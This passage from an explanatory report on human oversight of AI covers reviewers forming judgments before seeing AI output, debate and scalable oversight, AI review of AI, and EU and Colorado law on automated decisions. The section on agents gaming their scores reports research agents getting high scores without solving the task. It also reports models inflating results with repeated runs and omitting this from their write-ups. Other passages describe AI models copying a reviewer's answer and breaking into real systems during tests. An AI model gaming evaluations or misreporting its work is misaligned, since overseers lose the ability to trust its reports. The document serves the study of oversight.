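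Judging first made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. These differences are small, and the AI alone was more accurate than either group.

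Other experts have changed their judgments much more in response to AI, even after judging first. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists moved about halfway to the AI's estimate on average. The pathologists were estimating a percentage, which is easier to adjust a little than the yes-or-no findings for which the veterinary radiologists saw only flags and probabilities. The pathologists' first estimates were also weeks old. An analyst who has judged the 40 trials will next read a detailed argument, which could change her judgment more than a flag would.

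### When the model repeats the doctor's answer

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if doctors answer before seeing an AI's analysis. They gave 70 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases using a version of GPT-4 set up for the study. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis from the start. The other 43 first wrote down their own answers, then pasted them into the system with the case. Both groups could see a comparison of their analysis with the AI's and discuss it with the AI before submitting a final answer.

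The group that used AI first scored 85%, and the group that judged first scored 82%, up from 75% before it used AI. The 3-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

The two groups received different second opinions, so this result isn't clear evidence against judging first. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but in a sample of 58 cases they found that it often hadn't. When the doctor had gone first, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses reappeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases. When the AI had gone first, only 3% of its lists contained all three diagnoses that a doctor in the other group had given for the same patient. For recommended next steps, the figures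 were 52% and 24%.

The researchers decided on this check after the trial, and the sample covers only two of the six patients. Still, 48% and 3% correspond to 14 and 1 of 29 cases, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Doctors who judged first may therefore have done worse on the final diagnosis because the AI gave them fewer new ideas. To separate the effects of order and copying, a trial would need a third group whose doctors judge first but don't show the AI their answers.

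When the agent copies the analyst, the danger is that its answer looks like confirmation. In the earlier example, the analyst is right 70% of the time and the agent 90%. When they separately reached the same answer, it was right about 95% of the time. If the agent instead repeats her answer in half of all cases, the answers they share are right only 80% of the time. Her own judgment is as independent as before, but anyone who counts the agent's agreement as a second opinion will be far too confident.

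*Who Does What?* reports a similar result from a smaller test, in which a language model gave second opinions on medical reports. In six cases, the model agreed with the doctor whether the researchers told it the doctor's judgment was positive or negative.

The reviewer also has to keep her view from the model. This is easy for a single question, since she can submit the case without her answer. It is harder in a long conversation, where the wording of a question can reveal what she thinks. If the analyst asks the agent whether the discarded trials might be tampering, she can't treat its "yes" as independent support for her suspicion. She would learn more by giving the logs to a new session with no record of the conversation and asking what happened in them.

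### An AI that got steadily worse

Judging first should be most useful when a model that people trust begins to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The AI was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

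Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. Judging before seeing the AI's answer didn't prevent this. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. Only two answers were possible, so every mistake matched the AI's answer, and the participants who judged first ended up with that wrong answer 48% of the time.

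The 13-point gap doesn't establish that judging first made people worse, because a simple comparison with 24 people in each group has a margin of error of about 14 points. The researchers also mismatched sounds and pictures in the last block as an extra sign of malfunction, which may have affected the groups differently. But the experiment gives no sign that judging first helped.

Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes. Participants who judged first gave equally accurate first answers throughout, but became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. The researchers had told participants before the experiment that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

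That statement shows a weakness in another common proposal, telling reviewers how accurate the model is. An accuracy figure from past tests can mislead people once the system or its task changes. It isn't clear that showing the model's confidence in each case works better. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's explanation, plus its confidence whenever it was uncertain, did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

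Most participants missed a warning sign, which was how often their first answers disagreed with the AI's. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Her first answers will disagree with a 90% accurate AI in 30% of cases, with a 50% accurate AI in 50%, and with an AI that is always wrong in 75%. A hospital that stored first answers and tracked the disagreement rate could notice the failure even if no individual doctor did. Final answers would give a weaker signal, because doctors would have changed some of them to match the AI's.

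People outside a review may trust it too much just because the reviewer formed a view before seeing the AI's output. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to doctors who use AI for diagnosis disappeared when the doctor looked at the AI's output only after forming an independent view. But in the heart-sound experiment, forming a view first did not improve the final diagnoses. So a manager who hears that the analyst judged first should ask what her first judgment was.

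### What judging first costs

Judging first adds little time on short tasks. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues took 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six participants who hadn't followed the instructions throughout, the gap was 92 seconds, or about 15%. Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists took no longer on average when they judged first, partly because they often spent little time on the AI's output afterwards. Neither result is much of a guide to the time needed for a release report, because the agent may have needed thousands of steps to produce it and the analyst can't repeat them all.

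Reviewers also tend to dislike judging first. The veterinary radiologists called the AI useful for 17% of images when they had judged first and 36% when they hadn't, though the difference could be chance, since there were so few participants. People who see the first judgment as a formality may not take it seriously. An analyst in a hurry could type "probably safe" and then read the report, and her record would show an independent judgment that she never made. This is harder to do if she has to classify particular trials instead of giving an overall verdict.

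The most serious drawback is lower accuracy. Suppose again that the analyst is right 70% of the time and the agent 90%. If she revised only 5% of her disagreements, as the veterinary radiologists did, her final answers would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 90% if she had copied the agent.

But an organisation has to accept that loss only if her final answer decides the matter. Breast screening avoids this problem by sending disagreements to arbitration. A manager could do the same, accepting the verdict when the analyst and agent agree independently and having another person investigate the rest. In this example, that person would have to investigate 34 of every 100 cases. In English breast screening, the two readers disagree about only 3% to 4% of women, mostly because nearly all mammograms look normal. The extra work may not be worth it for a routine sales forecast, but it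 could easily be worth it for a release decision.

### Losing the ability to judge alone

A first judgment is useful only if the reviewer is skilled enough to make one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. Reviewers who mostly approve finished work get less practice in finding evidence and weighing alternatives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers commit to a view before seeing the agent's and regularly do the underlying task without AI. Their position paper doesn't test whether these measures preserve skill.

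The closest evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues in several centres. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. The doctors may have lost skill, but they may also have made less effort without the AI or seen different patients.

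Gan and Gan also explain why a sensible organisation might let skill decline. The better an automated checker is, the less a skilled human adds while the checker works, so the organisation has less reason to keep people practising. In their numerical model, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but it stops routine practice and detects only 21.5% when the checker first fails. An organisation with a weaker checker detects 86.8% while it works and 75.0% when it fails. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and don't describe real organisations, but they show how a better tool can leave people less prepared to work without it.

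Some professions require a minimum amount of practice for this reason. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, or else complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Recent practice does seem to matter. Among 126 airline pilots in a study that Gan and Gan cite, it was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than their total flying experience was.

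Forming a view first could give reviewers some of this practice in their ordinary work, because they have to do part of the analysis each time. That might justify the procedure even when it doesn't improve the current decision, though nobody has yet shown that it keeps reviewers' skills from fading.

### A procedure for the release report

The analyst can't redo all 1,000 trials, so her first judgment should focus on the agent's choices that could change the verdict. The procedure below combines the forensic rules with what the experiments suggest.

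| Step | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent completes its report before the analyst records any view, and a colleague locks it. Nobody tells the agent what she thinks. | Some: Everett and colleagues' check of 58 cases, and six medical reports in *Who Does What?* |
| 2 | The analyst writes down which trials should count, which failure rate matters and what limit applies. | Indirect: in the farm trial, choices like these largely settled the recommendation |
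| 3 | The colleague gives her the raw logs of the 40 discarded trials, mixed with 40 others and without the agent's labels. | Forensic proposals, but no test with AI agents |
| 4 | She classifies each log as a crash, possible tampering or a normal run, and records her confidence. | Mixed: fewer copied errors in the meal and teacher experiments, no benefit with heart sounds |
| 5 | She reads the report and records every change of mind. If she wants to change a confident judgment, a second reviewer examines that log without seeing her view or the agent's. | Proposed by Dror and colleagues, with observational support for blind second readings from breast screening |
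| 6 | The manager receives her first and final classifications and tracks how often the first ones differ from the agent's. | Follows from the arithmetic, but no trial has tested it |
| 7 | Between reports, she runs some tests without AI, and her employer checks her with seeded errors. | Observational for practice, mainly from pilots |

At ten minutes per log, step 4 takes about 13 hours, which fits within the few days she has. The colleague should take the logs directly from the test server, because an analyst who judges only what the agent saved still depends on the agent for her evidence.

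Suppose she confidently classifies 8 of the 40 discarded trials as possible tampering. Counting them as failures gives 11 in 968, or 1.1%, which is too high if the employer's limit is 1%. She then reads the agent's account of an overloaded server and is convinced by it. Under this procedure she can't simply drop the 8 trials. A second reviewer examines those logs, and the manager sees how she classified the trials before and after reading the account. In an ordinary review, the manager would have received a signed report with a failure rate of 0.3%.

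## Can people check a model that knows more than they do?

The procedure for the release report works only if the analyst can recognise tampering in a log. If the system used a technique she has never heard of, her first judgment would be wrong even though she formed it independently of the agent's.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge the work of models more capable than themselves. Most use AI to supply what the human judge lacks. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own answer for a person to consider. Developers hope to use the person's verdicts to train the model or to decide whether to trust it.

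A reviewer's verdict is useful only if it adds something to the model's own answer. If she approves everything the model produces, a developer who trains the model on her approvals rewards its errors as much as its right answers, so the training does not discourage those errors.

### A team that beat both of its members

In an encouraging early experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

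In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyse the conversations and doubt that cross-examining the model exposed its mistakes. If it had, longer conversations should have produced more correct answers. But on a test of factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best on questions where they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

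People presumably ask more about questions they find hard, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. But the team's success could come from a much simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and take the model's answers to the rest. The experiment's other test asked about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, so few could have known the answers beforehand. On that test, the number of messages made no significant difference.

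Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, so she would score 47.5% on her own. The table shows how she would score using this strategy with three different models.

| Model alone | Team, if her knowledge is unrelated to the model's | Team, if the model knows everything she knows |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 60% |
| 90% | 93% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99% |

With the weakest model, the team does much better than either she or the model does alone, even though she never weighs an argument or catches a model error about something she didn't already know. She contributes less as the model improves, and nothing once it knows everything she does.

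Experiments on human–AI teams in general have had similar results. In a meta-analysis of 106 such experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that when the AI was better than the people, the team typically did worse than the AI alone.

### Sixteen hours of research

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time to check. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban, an invented language.

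For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without generative AI, and revised their estimate again. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into when checking its answer.

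GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants scored 74% without GPT-4's suggestions and 73% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Each had spent roughly 16 hours on research, and on average they did no better than if they had copied GPT-4 every time.

The score doesn't show that participants copied GPT-4's answers. A reviewer who accepts 95% of GPT-4's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones would score 74%, and so would one who accepts 82% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The second reviewer's approval is better evidence that an answer is right, with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.1. Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their confidence gave some information about whether the answer was right.

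But their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

Finding no contradiction can be good evidence that an answer is right, but only if the search would probably have found one in a wrong answer. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search turns up an apparent contradiction for 5% of right answers. Finding nothing then raises the chance that the answer is right to 93% if the search turns up a contradiction for 80% of wrong answers, but only to 78% if it does so for 20% of them.

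A careful reviewer would therefore sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but her average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall. With the weaker search, finding nothing multiplies her odds by about 1.2. Finding a contradiction is rarer but divides them by 4, so her average confidence still falls on the logarithmic scale that Recchia and colleagues use. Their participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants may also have overestimated how good their searches were.

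GPT-4's suggestions were a poor guide to its own mistakes. Recchia and colleagues showed specialists the 12 questions it had got wrong. The specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions would have helped a non-expert find the right answer, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority. Participants who received the suggestions did significantly worse than those who didn't in the first of the experiment's two waves, but not in the second.

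These results come from tests of simple methods, using models released in 2023 and people without specialist training. Recchia and colleagues say the results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. A 2026 model would probably get many of the 48 questions right, so a fair repeat would need harder ones. Non-experts would then be even less likely to find the remaining errors in 20 minutes.

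### Hearing both sides

Debate might help because a person can often recognise a decisive fact that she couldn't have found on her own. Suppose one agent argues that the 40 discarded trials were ordinary crashes, and its opponent points to a line in one log where the system deleted a test file shortly before the crash. The analyst might have missed that line among thousands of others, but she can read it once the opponent points it out.

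Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges did better with debate in both studies. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

A judge who always agrees with such an adviser scores 50%, so this comparison is a weak test. In ordinary use, a model argues for its own answer. Copying GPT-4's answers gave a score of 75% in the freelancers' experiment, and copying a better model's would give a higher one. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model that argued for its own answer.

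A debate can still be useful for a sign-off when its verdicts are less accurate than the model's, because a judge who independently reaches the model's answer adds evidence that it is right. This works only if the judge doesn't know the model's answer, and on questions of safety she can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone assessing whether a model is aligned may already expect its answer to be yes and be inclined to believe it, because the model is usually right about other things.

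They also tested a simple method related to debate. In the extended version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four questions on the same subjects after chatting with GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People before consulting the model | 55% |
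| People after chatting with the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and chatting | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The arguments had no significant effect on accuracy overall. But when the model's own answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right significantly more often. This is promising for sign-off, where catching wrong answers matters most, but it comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. People who had read both arguments also gave slightly less accurate probability estimates overall, so the arguments may have left some of them unsure about answers that were right.

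Some participants did reach the right answer even though the model's original answer had been wrong. The researchers read all 72 conversations in which this happened. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Questioning a model can therefore work, at least when the model contradicts itself. A more capable model might argue for a wrong answer more consistently.

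### Agents that gamed their scores

Another approach is to have models do the research on oversight. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers used a weak model as a stand-in for people and had it teach a stronger one. The aim was to get the strong model to perform as well as it could despite having a teacher that knew less. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

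gap recovered = (strong model's score after teaching − teacher's score) / (strong model's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a strong model that reaches 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap. Two researchers recovered that share after seven days of work on existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They recovered 97% of the gap for about $18,000.

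Some of the agents' attempts raised the score without solving the problem. On maths tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. When asked to predict whether code was right, an agent ran the code against some tests and used the results. The researchers caught these attempts and disqualified them.

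The score couldn't have exposed either trick, because the answers were correct. Somebody had to look at the method and see that it had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. The researchers could do this because they understood what the agents had done. Anthropic warns that models could eventually produce an "alien science" that people can't verify.

Someone could wrongly read even the legitimate 97% as a general result. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on new maths tasks but only 47% on coding, and it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

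Agents can also mislead readers about their results without stating anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, adjusted for how much Sol's slowed training. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

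Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

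A reviewer who read only these write-ups could have checked every sentence and still approved a useless method. Epoch's researchers had the transcripts and the expertise to check each result. But a reviewer who knew much less than the model could also have caught the reruns, by comparing the number of runs in the write-up with the number in the computing logs. Likewise, the analyst reviewing the release report may not recognise every form of tampering, but she can count how many times the agent ran each test and ask why it reported only some of the results.

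### When a developer's models help assess its models

Developers often have far more material than people can read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. An agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic identified three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found these only while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

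The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 working years. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is a small test of the review, like catching four seeded errors. The calculation used for seeded errors shows that this result is compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%. All four incidents also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them shows little about whether Claude would recognise a different kind of incident.

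Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, argue for letting a model check its own conversations. After Claude responds to a user, it follows an added instruction to assess whether the conversation involves misuse. Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Zhang and colleagues expect it to improve as models do, because the model that holds the conversation also assesses it.

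This is good evidence that a model's self-checks can find real problems. But the 78% figure measures agreement between two AI systems, so it leaves out harmful conversations that neither system detected. The result is also about misuse by people, and a misaligned model might reliably report a user's misconduct but still hide its own.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. An objection from Claude would be useful because a reader could check whether it holds. An endorsement would be worth much less, since the assessment is about Claude models.

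An outside evaluator can reach the same conclusion as a developer using partly different evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed with an earlier Anthropic report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. But METR found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this, and relied partly on its own evaluations of the model. A reviewer who had only copied Anthropic's conclusion could not have told readers that there was better support for it than the report gave.

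In October, Jurkovic and colleagues also agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but they called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and that reason won't hold once models become more capable.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can check only part of the reasoning. In its companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several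 plausible interpretations. So even experts with good access can be unsure what the evidence shows.

### The mistake that both models miss

Checking an agent's work with a second model helps only if the second model catches what the first one missed. Suppose 1,000 release reports each contain one serious problem, and that the agent and the second model each find 90% of the problems:

| | Agent found it | Agent missed it | Total |
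|---|---|---|---|
| Second model found it | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Second model missed it | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the second model would find 90 of the agent's 100 misses and leave 10. Here it finds only 40 and leaves 60, because the models tend to miss the same things. If they always missed the same things, it would leave all 100.

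An ordinary test of the second model wouldn't reveal this. If the employer planted problems chosen at random from the 1,000, the second model would miss only 10% of them, which looks good. But it misses 60% of the problems that the agent has already missed, which are the ones that matter. The employer should therefore test it on real mistakes the agent has made.

Models from the same developer are likely to share blind spots because they often have similar training. Models from different developers may share some too, just as separate teams can make the same choices when their models have the same defaults. A second model could also recognise a problem and conceal it. The analyst would see two reports that agree whether the second model missed the problem or concealed it.

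If the reviewer knew enough, she could find a problem that both models missed. If she doesn't, she is likely to approve a report with such a problem as readily as a sound one, so her signature is almost no evidence that the report is free of such problems. This is true even if she reads both reports closely and understands every argument in them.

The usual oversight methods don't solve this by themselves. A form of tampering that a model can't recognise won't come up in a debate between two copies of that model. The freelancers who followed GPT-4's suggestions had a similar difficulty, because the suggestions about where to look for the mistake came from the model that had made it.

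A model can still help check its own work if it has the relevant knowledge but didn't use it the first time. That may be why arguments for both answers helped people when GPT-3.5's first answer was wrong. Asking a model to argue the other side can bring out knowledge it didn't use, but not knowledge it lacks.

### Results that a machine can check

A reviewer can check some results without knowing as much as the model, and formal proofs are the clearest example. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called a kernel checks each step. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or on understanding the idea behind it.

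The checker's kernel doesn't use the model's judgment, so it doesn't share the model's blind spots. It accepts almost no wrong proofs, however convincing the model's explanation is, so its approval has a very large likelihood ratio in the calculation of what a signature adds. A person can therefore rely on the result even if they could never have found the proof themselves.

The analyst still has to judge whether the theorem says what people think it says. Suppose an agent proves that a program never deletes a file from the test folder. Even if the proof is flawless, the program could overwrite a file's contents or move the file to another folder. To notice this, she has to read the theorem's statement and its definitions, but not the proof, which may be thousands of lines long. This makes her job much easier, though a model could write a statement so complicated that she can't tell what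 it means.

Many simpler checks work the same way. A script can recalculate the failure rate from the raw logs, confirm that the report lists every trial, and rerun the analysis with the 40 discarded trials included. If the analyst or a colleague wrote the script, or it is simple enough for her to read, she doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of the numbers. The logs still have to come directly from the test server.

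An automatic score is not enough. In Anthropic's work with automated researchers, the scoring system measured correct answers accurately. A high score was supposed to mean that a strong model had learned from a weak teacher, but some of the agents found ways to get high scores without that learning. A machine check avoids the problem of shared blind spots only for the exact claim it checks.

No one has a formal definition of "safe to release" that a machine could check, and a proof about a short program doesn't extend to everything a large AI system might do. The analyst can let machines check the arithmetic, the completeness of the records and any properties someone has formally defined. That leaves her more time for the remaining judgments, such as whether the tests measured the right dangers and whether the 40 trials belong in the count. On those questions, her signature adds assurance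 only to the extent that she can notice when the agent is wrong.

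## How do laws and organisations check that a review was real?

The main laws on automated decisions in Europe and the United States define a genuine review by things that leave a record, such as the reviewer's training, her authority to disagree and the other material she consulted. They don't require a test of whether she would notice a wrong output. These laws cover decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, so they wouldn't normally apply to the analyst's release report. But their definitions are more detailed than those of most organisations, and an employer could borrow from them when writing its own rules for sign-off.

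### The EU AI Act and awareness of bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that covers many uses in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The company that develops the system (the "provider") must enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency called automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that names one.

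Article 26 separately requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention automation bias, although deployers control many of its causes. A company that sells hiring software can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop an employer from giving one recruiter 300 applications a day. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers, as far as they control the causes of the bias, also have a duty to make overseers aware of it.

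Both duties were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028.

Making people aware of the bias does little to prevent it. The doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on language models still did worse with flawed advice, and warnings didn't stop biased writing suggestions from shifting people's opinions. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty by only displaying a notice. They would rather read it together with Article 14's requirement of effective oversight, which would require providers to take measures that make the bias less likely.

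Even on that reading, a regulator would struggle to prove a violation. It can rarely tell from one bad decision that automation bias was the cause, and rerunning a company's review process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of the review and check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

The experts would often have no correct answer to compare the decision with. In an example the paper discusses, the provider of a hiring system considers a result unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer might still judge the process fair, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If she lets the result stand, nobody can show from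 the numbers alone that she deferred to the system.

A provider worried about penalties could also overcorrect by designing its system to make overseers doubt good outputs. The mistaken overrides would then harm the employer and the job applicants.

### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are "based solely on automated processing". European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that an organisation can't avoid this restriction by having an employee approve each decision as a token gesture. They require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

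The EU Court of Justice extended the protection in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

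The judges wanted to close a gap. If the lender alone had made a decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

This approach has an advantage over asking reviewers about their work, because it looks at what happens after a low score across many applications. But a lender's staff might have refused most of the same people based on their income and debts alone. The court didn't have to settle that to protect the applicant, but a manager who wants to know what a signature adds does, and could find out by hiding the score in a random sample of applications. If staff refuse 95% of low scorers when they see the score and 60% when they don't, seeing the score causes the refusal of at least 35 in every 100 low scorers.

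The release report could work like a credit score. If the managers release every system with a reported failure rate below 1%, the choice that produced the 0.3% figure in practice determines the release before anyone signs.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law on automated decision-making takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that "materially influence" important decisions about people. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the statute defines this to mean that the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome.

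The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. The central rule, quoted by Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, applies when an employer reviews a system's score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person "before or during the decision-making process". The output is then presumed to have materially influenced the decision unless the employer shows otherwise.

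The rules include an example from hiring. A manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, and the law firm Fisher Phillips writes that "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal." The employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the interviews and the review of work samples. It would have no such evidence if the manager had simply hired the person at the top of the AI's ranking.

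An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, had reasonable time to do so, and had the necessary authority and expertise. Evidence that the employer decided against the AI's output also counts.

If an employer fails to rebut the presumption, the law's duties apply, but this doesn't mean that the employer broke the law or discriminated against anyone. A rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the AI's role within 30 days and can ask for a human to review the decision. The rules forbid using AI to assist in that review, but the new reviewer may still know that the first one rejected the candidate. In breast screening, second readers who could see that the first had recalled a woman disagreed somewhat less often.

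Staney notes that the rules were not yet final in early December. A court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling in a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### Is the presumption fair to a careful reviewer?

An October draft of the rules applied the presumption only when the decision was consistent with the AI's output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption also covers a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion on independent grounds.

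The objection is right about what agreement shows, since a recruiter and an AI system that are both usually right will often agree anyway. The October draft would have required the employer to produce evidence for every case in which the two agreed and the recruiter saw the system's output, even if the output had never changed her mind.

But someone has to carry the burden of proof, and it seems reasonable to put it on the employer, provided the evidence it can offer has some bearing on whether the recruiter judged independently. The applicant can't see the recruiter's notes, and the recruiter may not know how much the score influenced her. The employer can keep records, hide the score until she has reached a view, or not use a score at all.

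In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed two alternative standards on this point. One explicitly accepted proof that the decision-maker "recorded an independent judgment before the ADMT output was made available" (ADMT is the law's term for such systems). The other depended on whether the decision-maker had reviewed substantial other information and whether that information supported the outcome. Disappointingly, the department chose the second. Crenshaw reports that the October draft also allowed "other contemporaneous evidence", so an employer could perhaps still have offered a judgment recorded before the output was available, but it had less reason to collect one.

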